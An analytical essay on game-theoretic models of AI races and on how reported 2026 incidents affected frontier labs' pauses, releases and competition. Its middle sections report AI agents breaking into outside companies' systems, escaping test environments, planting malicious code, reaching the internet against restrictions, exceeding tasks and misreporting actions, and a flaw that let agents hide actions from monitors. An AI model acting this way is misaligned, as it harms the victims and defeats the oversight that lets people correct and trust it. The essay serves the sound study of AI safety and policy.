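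The scenario was wrong about 2026, when neither progress nor investment stopped. It illustrates what could happen and is not evidence of how likely that is. But both endings depend on one company still being willing to bet on a larger run after its competitors have given up, and one such company would be enough to restart the race.

The closest test so far came in late 2024, when pre-training results were disappointing. The companies kept racing, but a replacement method, reinforcement learning, already existed. If several years passed without a replacement, investors and researchers might give up more readily.

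How suddenly the race restarted would depend on the cause of the stall. If developers had run out of data or ideas while spending on chips stayed level, the world's computing power could triple in two years, as in the earlier example, and a new method could use the extra compute at once. If the stall came from a shortage of chips or money, there would be much less extra compute to use. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* warns that governments would be unlikely to use the stall to prepare, because a plateau reduces political interest in safety.

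## What do models of technology races predict when danger or bad news increases?

A plateau would change what the companies can gain from racing, while an accident would change what they believe about the danger. In formal models of technology races, competitors who come to see more danger sometimes slow down, but sometimes they carry on as before or take more risks. These models specify what each competitor can choose and what each outcome is worth to it. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

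### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race has four steps:

1. Each team gets a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins and builds its AI.
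4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms every team.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The number μ sets how much capability matters. When μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them. When μ is much larger, skipping precautions rarely changes the winner.

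When two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and each extra win is worth s, so it gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half of the races anyway, and its AI is now 0.01 more likely to fail in those, so it loses 0.01 × ½. The gain and loss are equal at s = ½, so half of these races end in disaster. With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

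A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so less capable teams take fewer precautions. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. At e = 1, a team that is ahead by 0.1 takes 10% of full precautions, because if it took more, a rival could overtake it by taking fewer. The table shows the chance of disaster under these formulas.

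| Teams | Enmity e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and the danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when μ is high and teams know only their own capability, because a larger field is then less likely to produce a weak and reckless winner. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer model in which extra companies also increase the danger, as each additional firm leads all of them to spend a larger share of their resources on speed.

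### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between rival states over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

A simplified calculation shows why a laggard, the competitor that is behind, might gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Gambling is then better than waiting if

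e > d / (w + d)

With a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster, the laggard gambles if enmity (e) is above one third. In the full model, waiting is more attractive because the laggard might catch up, so it gambles only if enmity is high and its less advanced technology has a reasonable chance of winning. When both conditions hold, a race with a clear leader is more dangerous than a tie, because a laggard that catches up can deploy equally powerful technology more safely. Otherwise the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

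*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led participants to make unsafe choices in a game where pairs repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The behaviour of individuals in a short game is only weak evidence of how a company with directors, lawyers and customers would behave.

### What rivals know about each other

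In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub>, again capability minus safety, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>2</sub>)))

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is, or how reliably a small lead produces a win. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10, and over 99% when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners increases the chance of winning by more.

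When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but sharply reduce safety to get ahead if they are close. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, which showed it was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, pushed the American programme forward, and the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958. In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of his country's output but offered no proof. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers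 chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

### What an accident should change

None of these models includes an accident that the competitors survive and learn from. The models can represent one only as a change in the competitors' beliefs, and its effect depends on which belief changes. The table starts from Armstrong and colleagues' race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, and changes one belief at a time.

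| What the teams come to believe | Change in the model | Precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the accident) | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | | 42% |
| A disaster would be twice as bad | e falls to 0.25 | More | 23% |
| One AI in five fails whatever the precautions | None | The same | 53% |
| Each precaution costs twice as much speed | μ in effect halves | Fewer | 67% |
| Losing to a rival would be twice as bad | e rises to 1 | Fewer | 67% |

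Enmity is the harm from losing the race divided by the harm from a disaster, so it falls when a disaster looks worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove a similar result. In all three of their information conditions, expected safety rises or stays the same as disasters become more harmful.

The unavoidable danger in the third row has no effect on precautions because it threatens a team equally whether the team or its rival wins. Every payoff shrinks by a fifth, so the comparison between them stays the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a shared loss cancels out in the same way in a model of when to invest. A large possible loss is normally a reason to delay an irreversible investment, but waiting gives no protection if a rival's investment would cause the same loss.

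The bottom row matters because the events most likely to frighten people may also show how powerful AI is. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they exposed a failure of control and showed what such agents can do. A competitor could conclude that AI is more dangerous than it had thought, that falling behind would do it more harm, or both. An incident may also make a race more decisive by showing that a method works, so that rivals know where to put their effort. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret.

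In Stafford and colleagues' model, bad news changes what the two sides do only if it pushes the believed risk past a threshold. In an example with e = 0.3, in the least dangerous equilibrium at each level of risk, both sides deploy their most powerful technology as long as each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. News that raises the believed risk from 10% to 15% would change nothing, while news that raises it to 22% would stop both from deploying. With higher enmity, it takes worse news to stop them. In the simplified calculation above, doubling the chance of disaster from 10% to 20% raises the enmity at which a laggard gambles from a third to a half. But a laggard that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster gambles whatever the risk.

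An accident may also change what rivals know about each other. If an investigation shows that one lab is far ahead, a lab with no hope of catching up may give up, but one that still has a chance may take more risks. If it shows that the labs are almost level, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts less safety, especially in a decisive race. If it leaves the labs unsure who is ahead, those that wrongly believe they are behind may take the most risks, as the United States did in the missile race.

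### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

People in the industry usually describe the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players have no reason to keep a promise to cooperate unless there is a penalty for breaking it. Researchers often apply the same game to countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-round version in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but they sabotage each other instead.

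*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post, argues that the race may be a stag hunt, or assurance game. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, but hunts hares if he doubts that the other will. In such a game, cooperation is stable without penalties once each player is confident that the other will cooperate.

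An invented example shows how danger can turn one game into the other. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each can expect 50. If only one races, it can expect 80 and the other 20. Racing can cause a disaster that destroys the prize. The risk is the same whether one lab races or both do, and there is no risk if both go slowly.

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Race alone | Both slow | Both race | Slow alone | How sure a lab must be that the other will slow |
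|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 50 | 40 | 16 | Racing is better even if it is certain |
| 40% | 48 | 50 | 30 | 12 | 90% |
| 60% | 32 | 50 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 80% | 16 | 50 | 10 | 4 | 15% |

With a 20% chance of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 37.5% it is an assurance game, and as the danger grows, a lab needs less confidence that its rival will slow down before doing so itself. But if the rival is certain to race, racing is worth 2.5 times as much as slowing at every level of danger, because the danger reduces the value of both choices by the same proportion. Bad news can therefore make an agreement easier to reach without giving either lab a reason to slow down alone. Slowing alone can become the better choice if a second racing lab adds enough danger. For example, if the chance of disaster were 40% with one lab racing and 80% with two, slowing alone would be worth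 12 and joining the race 10.

The value of a lead matters as much as the danger. If racing alone gave a lab a payoff of 55 instead of 80, the game would become an assurance game once the danger reached about 9%. A lead that lasts seven weeks may be worth little, which would make an assurance game the better description. If a lead could grow through recursive self-improvement, the prisoner's dilemma would fit better. Trust is also harder to establish with more competitors. If a lab needed to be 40% sure that all four of its main American rivals would slow, and treated their decisions as independent, it would have to be about 80% sure of each.

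Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The outcome depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur, compares with two cutoffs:

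lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

In one of their examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs for the hazard are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma, though the public might. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. At a hazard of 0.9, for example, two level firms would each get 0.40 per unit of current profit by pacing together and about 0.34 by racing. Above 1, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

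A higher hazard therefore favours restraint, but other bad news does not. If an accident showed that safety was improving at a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and firms facing a constant hazard of 0.6 could no longer sustain pacing. Firms that discover they are very far ahead of safety may also race on, because they would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide new models before releasing them can cheat and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore lasts only if firms can hide models only briefly. This is one reason verification matters to proposals for a slowdown.

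Other work questions whether racing is always the better choice. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

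Statements by the labs' leaders fit the assurance game better. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. But a lab that intended to cheat would also call for everyone to slow down. Better evidence would be what a lab did when it was sure that its rivals had stopped, but no lab has yet been in that position. A lab could also trust its American competitors to slow down and still believe that Chinese developers would not.

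### How much of the danger each lab counts

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strongly competition could outweigh fear. In the model, three labs choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable while AI is taking over AI research. Each lab bears only a third of the danger its speed adds, so with a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a lab with no prize to win would accept a month's delay if it cut the total hazard by at least 0.75 percentage points (three times 0.25). In the baseline, a month's delay would cut the hazard by 8.3 points, but the labs race anyway because of the commercial prize.

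In Gan's model, if bad news doubled what a month's delay could save, labs would slow down only until the saving fell back to the level at which they were willing to race. If one lab slowed to the jointly best pace, its rivals would only partly match it. When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the model shows how the incentives work but does not forecast a catastrophe.

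### Assumptions that fit the labs badly

Armstrong and colleagues model a race with one finish line and one winner. Real AI labs have traded the lead for years, and several earn money at the same time. They are closer to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which earn profits throughout the race. Companies that expect no final winner have less reason to risk everything to finish first.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues', only the winner's finished product can cause a disaster. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and a lab in third place could have caused a similar one. Gan's model is more realistic here because any lab can cause a catastrophe while still developing its models. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined races in which the loser's technology adds to the danger. Each state then takes fewer precautions because it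 receives less of the benefit from them.

The models also assume that safety work only slows a lab down, although customers will pay for reliable agents, and a lab that loses control of its systems may have to stop work. An accident could therefore persuade a lab to spend more on safety for commercial reasons. Lawsuits, lost customers and closer regulation would mostly hurt the company responsible. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still hold when a disaster harms only the side that causes it, but they did not model courts or regulators.

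Competitors in these models agree about the danger, but real ones do not, and an accident may convince only some of them that it is serious. Those labs would then slow down while the rest carried on, and the lead could pass to the labs least worried about safety.

A company is also not a single player. Many of the labs' own employees signed the petition for a slowdown, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced in September that he was leaving. Staff who are hard to replace can make racing more difficult for their employer after an accident, even if its rivals keep going.

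## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

AI companies have now received some of the bad news described in models of the AI race. In the summer of 2026, the frontier labs' AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. The break-ins did harm but killed no one. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for days or weeks and then restarted most of it. Google released four models soon afterwards, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue kept growing.

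### Who the agents harmed

In July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. Hugging Face caught the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July. It then knew only that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own.

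On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute described similar behaviour in its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) put the total at 19 unsanctioned actions. In some of them, a model tried to invent an online persona or to slip harmful code into open-source software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was behind most of the 19, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two. Meta also reported that models had escaped from test environments inside the company.

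Another OpenAI model accessed a database of Australia's health system, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It found these cases by reviewing its models' past activity, so some agents had been misbehaving before anyone noticed.

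OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It kept working until the breach of another company's systems led it to stop. Altman called the breach the first he had felt "viscerally". This is some evidence that labs respond more to outside harm than to private bad news, although the public breach was also more serious.

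### What the labs stopped

In 2026 the labs both delayed releases and stopped training. Of the two, only stopping training prevents a lab from improving the model. Most of the dates below come from company posts: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An RL environment is a practice task with a program that scores the model's attempts.

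| When | Lab | What it stopped | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, for about a month | Anthropic | All changes to the RL environments it uses for its main models | Rebuilt its checks, then readmitted environments that passed |
| From late July | OpenAI | Running its best models in research clusters with tools that could reach the internet | Quickly restored a limited version, then decided case by case |
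| Two weeks, over by 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Restarted with stricter isolation and monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Restarted it, but kept some small experimental runs on hold |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Restarted each piece of work once it met the rules |
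| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Restarted both by the end of the month |
| Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Restarted most and kept some on hold |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and testing its most capable models, and running them with tools | Restarted without internet access |
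| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI's August pause was narrower than the headlines suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The hold on the largest run lasted longer, but OpenAI did not say when it began. If it began when the company took responsibility for the breach on 21 July, it lasted a little over five weeks.

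The two pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days. At the usual pace of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a complete stop of 25 days would set a lab back about one point. Rival labs' best models differ by more than that from month to month. The actual setback could be smaller, because much of the research continued, or larger, because a delay to one run can hold up the work that depends on it.

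OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but figures are available only for smaller items. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the breach had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. In August the press reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion, and at that rate the company takes in $4 million to $15 million in one to three hours.

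OpenAI now requires automatic checks on all RL training and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this ongoing monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. Even if the extra 20% applied to all of a lab's compute, a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year would make it up in about seven weeks (ln 1.2 / ln 4 = 0.13 years). Labs in a close race may be unwilling to lose even seven weeks, but this would be a one-time delay.

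OpenAI reacted more strongly in September, although the incident was much smaller. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then stopped nearly all work that let its most capable models use tools, for 11 days. Under a rule OpenAI wrote in August, staff should respond to the most serious alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the rule covered this alert, staff were slow to follow it, but the company as a whole had become much quicker to stop.

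Anthropic's biggest reassignment of staff began in April, before any of these incidents became public. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic says it did this because its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and because it was using far more agents internally. The July incidents cannot have caused these changes, but they did reveal that Anthropic had not properly monitored tests by outside companies.

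### Did the pauses make the models safer?

OpenAI reported a large improvement in GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. In its tests, a model given a very hard hacking task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install. Both results can be true because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, and OpenAI's covered only behaviour similar to the July breach.

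The gains did not fully carry over to the next model. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking, and it did not always report its actions accurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off between making a model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority. OpenAI had recently promised stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so its decision to shelve the model suggests that the new checks worked but the underlying problem remained.

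OpenAI used part of the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences, which brought concrete benefits. The agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. They also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software relies on, so people outside OpenAI benefit too.

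Outsiders had less opportunity to check the repairs. In a pilot review published on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research found several other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

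### What rivals did in the same weeks

On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the report's safeguards. Four days later, OpenAI announced its two-week pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging just as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

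The two companies' actions differed less than their statements. Anthropic disclosed in its 31 August post that it too had halted its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Both companies had restricted part of their RL at about the same time, each in response to its own incidents. Neither said it had acted because the other had, so the episode doesn't show whether one lab will match another's restraint.

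| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Pauses some RL; holds back Astra | Pauses higher-risk RL; says a wider pause is unnecessary | No Gemini 4 model yet |
| 1 to 19 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run | Most RL running again | No Gemini 4 model yet |
| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses its top models' training; shelves GPT-6.1 Astra; releases a cheaper model | Releases a cheaper model | Shows Gemini 4 Argon to a small group |
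| 2 October to 9 November | Training again, but announces this only on 23 October | Works with METR on its assessment | Releases Argon widely; shows Carbon to security specialists |
| 10 to 19 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Releases Fable 5.2 and sells shares to the public | Releases Carbon widely, then Hydrogen and Neon |

OpenAI kept selling new models while its main training was on hold. It released a cheaper model on 22 September, two days into the pause. Soon after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Customers therefore still got new models in the autumn, which made the shelving less expensive for OpenAI.

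Google did not announce a similar halt and was the most visible beneficiary. At the end of September it showed Gemini 4 Argon to a few testers, trusted partners and government users. It opened the model to paying customers on 13 October (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). It released Carbon to people who defend computer systems on 28 October and to everyone on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Hydrogen, a cheaper model for everyday tasks, came out on 12 November, and Neon on 18 November.

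Google tested both Argon and Carbon with limited groups for about two weeks, so it was not ignoring the danger. But a staged release differs from a training pause because a company can use the model internally while its customers wait. Google says Argon raised the amount of code that agents contributed inside the company by more than 35%. If this happened while outsiders had only limited access, the delay cost Google some sales without slowing its research.

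Google almost certainly decided to build Argon and Carbon before September, because training and testing a model takes months. It could have brought a release forward to exploit OpenAI's difficulties, but the timing doesn't prove that it did. Cutting prices would have been another quick response. Argon's introductory price was low, at $2 per million input tokens compared with $10 for GPT-6 Astra, but the price war was already under way.

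### Customers and investors stayed

Both companies' reported revenue kept rising after the incidents. Anthropic's grew 47% in the quarter when it disclosed its own incidents. It may have lost some sales because of them, but any loss was small compared with the growth in demand.

The incidents may also have led companies to buy more AI. A model that can break into well-defended systems is alarming, but it is also useful to the people who defend them. Google released Carbon first through a programme for defenders, and ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) reported that the model set records on two tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. Before July, a customer might have doubted that AI agents could do such work without help.

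Investors also stayed, valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in its record listing even though it had already disclosed several breaches and publicly called for the industry to slow down. That was less than the company might have expected in early October, but general worry about AI spending could explain the difference. Investors evidently did not expect the incidents or the calls for restraint to reduce its profits much.

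Security work may have contributed to Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter, but the company spent so much on compute that the loss is weak evidence of what the incidents cost.

### Governments got more involved but would not pause

In April, after Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find and exploit old, undetected flaws in widely used software, the Trump administration began to act as a gatekeeper for new models. This was before the July breach. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement raised the question of who is liable when a company's AI commits a break-in that none of its staff ordered. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, since its chief executive believed OpenAI had acted without malice.

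None of this amounted to support for a slowdown. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios reported his remark alongside criticism from Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. If he is right, the company's lobbying was at odds with its voluntary pauses.

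In the race models' terms, Bessent treated losing to China as worse than an accident, which keeps enmity high however dangerous AI looks. Officials also have an economic reason to be cautious about a pause. According to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a third of American wealth is in those shares.

Opinion inside the labs moved further. The campaign to slow AI once consisted mostly of sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres, but by September it included co-founders and chief scientists of the labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Such statements may matter more than a rise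 in public worry, because the labs find these people hard to replace. Yet both men's companies released more capable models within weeks.

### The lead moved

When Google launched Carbon at the end of October, the model led Artificial Analysis's index. By 18 November, Neon had scored two points more than Carbon but ranked third, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was ahead of both. The index showed no sign of a lull, though it measures only released models and Google published these rankings itself.

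OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so its top model line was delayed only briefly. If the shelved model would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 extra days for a new Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

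Progress inside the labs also continued. METR found that Anthropic sped up over a year that included the August halts, and OpenAI's agents were better at research tasks in October than in March. A few weeks of partial pauses would be hard to see in either trend.

Competitive pressure could have fallen without release dates showing it, if each lab had become more confident that the others would wait for safety. There is a little evidence for this. Both leading labs called for an agreement, and in November Anthropic delayed its next large pre-training run. OpenAI had also shown that a lab can stop for 11 days, or hold back its largest run for several weeks, and remain among the leaders. The employees' petition claimed that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind, but this seems too strong for delays of a few weeks. It may still be true for a delay of several months, which would give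 followers enough time to catch up.

Secrecy limited how much trust the pauses could build. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced it 22 days later. A rival that had slowed down because it believed OpenAI was still paused would have lost three weeks.

### Other reasons to stop

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler considered less noble reasons for the August lull. The labs might have wanted to cut spending before selling shares, they might have run short of compute, or they might have hoped to shut out smaller competitors by encouraging strict rules. He also took seriously the possibility that they were frightened by what they saw. He compared the lull to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The AI companies had no rule against overtaking, and Google passed OpenAI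 in October.

The evidence for these motives is uneven. A shortage of compute could explain why OpenAI was willing to pause RL, since it could use some of the chips to serve paying customers, but the company did not disclose how it used them. Saving money is a weaker explanation, because the pauses were short and OpenAI restarted the largest run as soon as it judged the safeguards ready. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra served a commercial purpose as well as a safety purpose, because businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how a lab would treat a model that worked well for its customers but was dangerous to others.

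The labs also chose what to stop, wrote the conditions for restarting and decided when they had met them. Disclosure was mostly voluntary too. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, though it was working on one. The known incidents are therefore those that the labs, their testers or their victims noticed and chose to reveal, so a lab that looked less carefully for incidents would appear safer.

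The effect of the harm alone can't be isolated because two things changed at once in August. OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. The breach was an accident, but the evidence about Astra was also a sign that OpenAI's technology was getting ahead. OpenAI released Astra, with restrictions on its hacking abilities, two days after confirming that it could carry out such attacks.

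## Would a much larger disaster stop the race?

The AI break-ins of 2026 killed no one and delayed the labs by weeks. Many people who worry about AI expect a worse event, short of global catastrophe, to be a warning shot with a lasting effect. Past shocks to other technologies only partly support this. Some ended a technology's growth in one country or at one company, others led to pauses of one to three years, and at least one started a race.

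### Why a disaster might stop AI research

The optimistic argument depends on the public having someone to blame. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Covid is a poor guide to the response. The pandemic killed millions of people and led to little preparation for the next one, but the public saw it as a natural event with no culprit. The post instead uses the example of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. No deaths have been conclusively linked to the accident, but by the post's account, anti-nuclear activists then got reactors regulated so heavily that building new ones no longer made financial sense.

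If reporters could blame a large technology company for mass deaths, the post predicts something like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Politicians would create powerful new agencies, take some poorly targeted measures and impose heavy burdens on anyone doing similar work. The responsible company would at least shut down its AI research.

Readers of the post objected that rules on civilian nuclear power left military uses almost untouched, and that AI research could move to other countries. They also said the cause of a disaster might be unclear. In one reader's scenario, a nuclear warhead explodes in a city, and some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls while others blame thieves, human hackers or poor security. A year later the evidence points to AI, but the public has lost interest.

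Another reader thought the outcome would depend on hardware. Governments have tried and failed to ban strong encryption, because anyone can run it on an old laptop. Rules would work much better on AI that needs expensive, specialised chips, as frontier training does. A government could probably find the largest training runs on its own territory if it wanted to stop them.

### Why it might teach the wrong lesson

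Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), doubt that a disaster would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people would not survive a hostile superintelligence long enough to learn from it. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might learn lessons from it that apply only to weak systems.

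If a terrorist used AI to design a deadly virus, the labs could reply that bad users are the danger and that they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say the model was too stupid to notice and that a more intelligent one is the solution. Either reply would speed up the work that Yudkowsky and Soares consider most dangerous.

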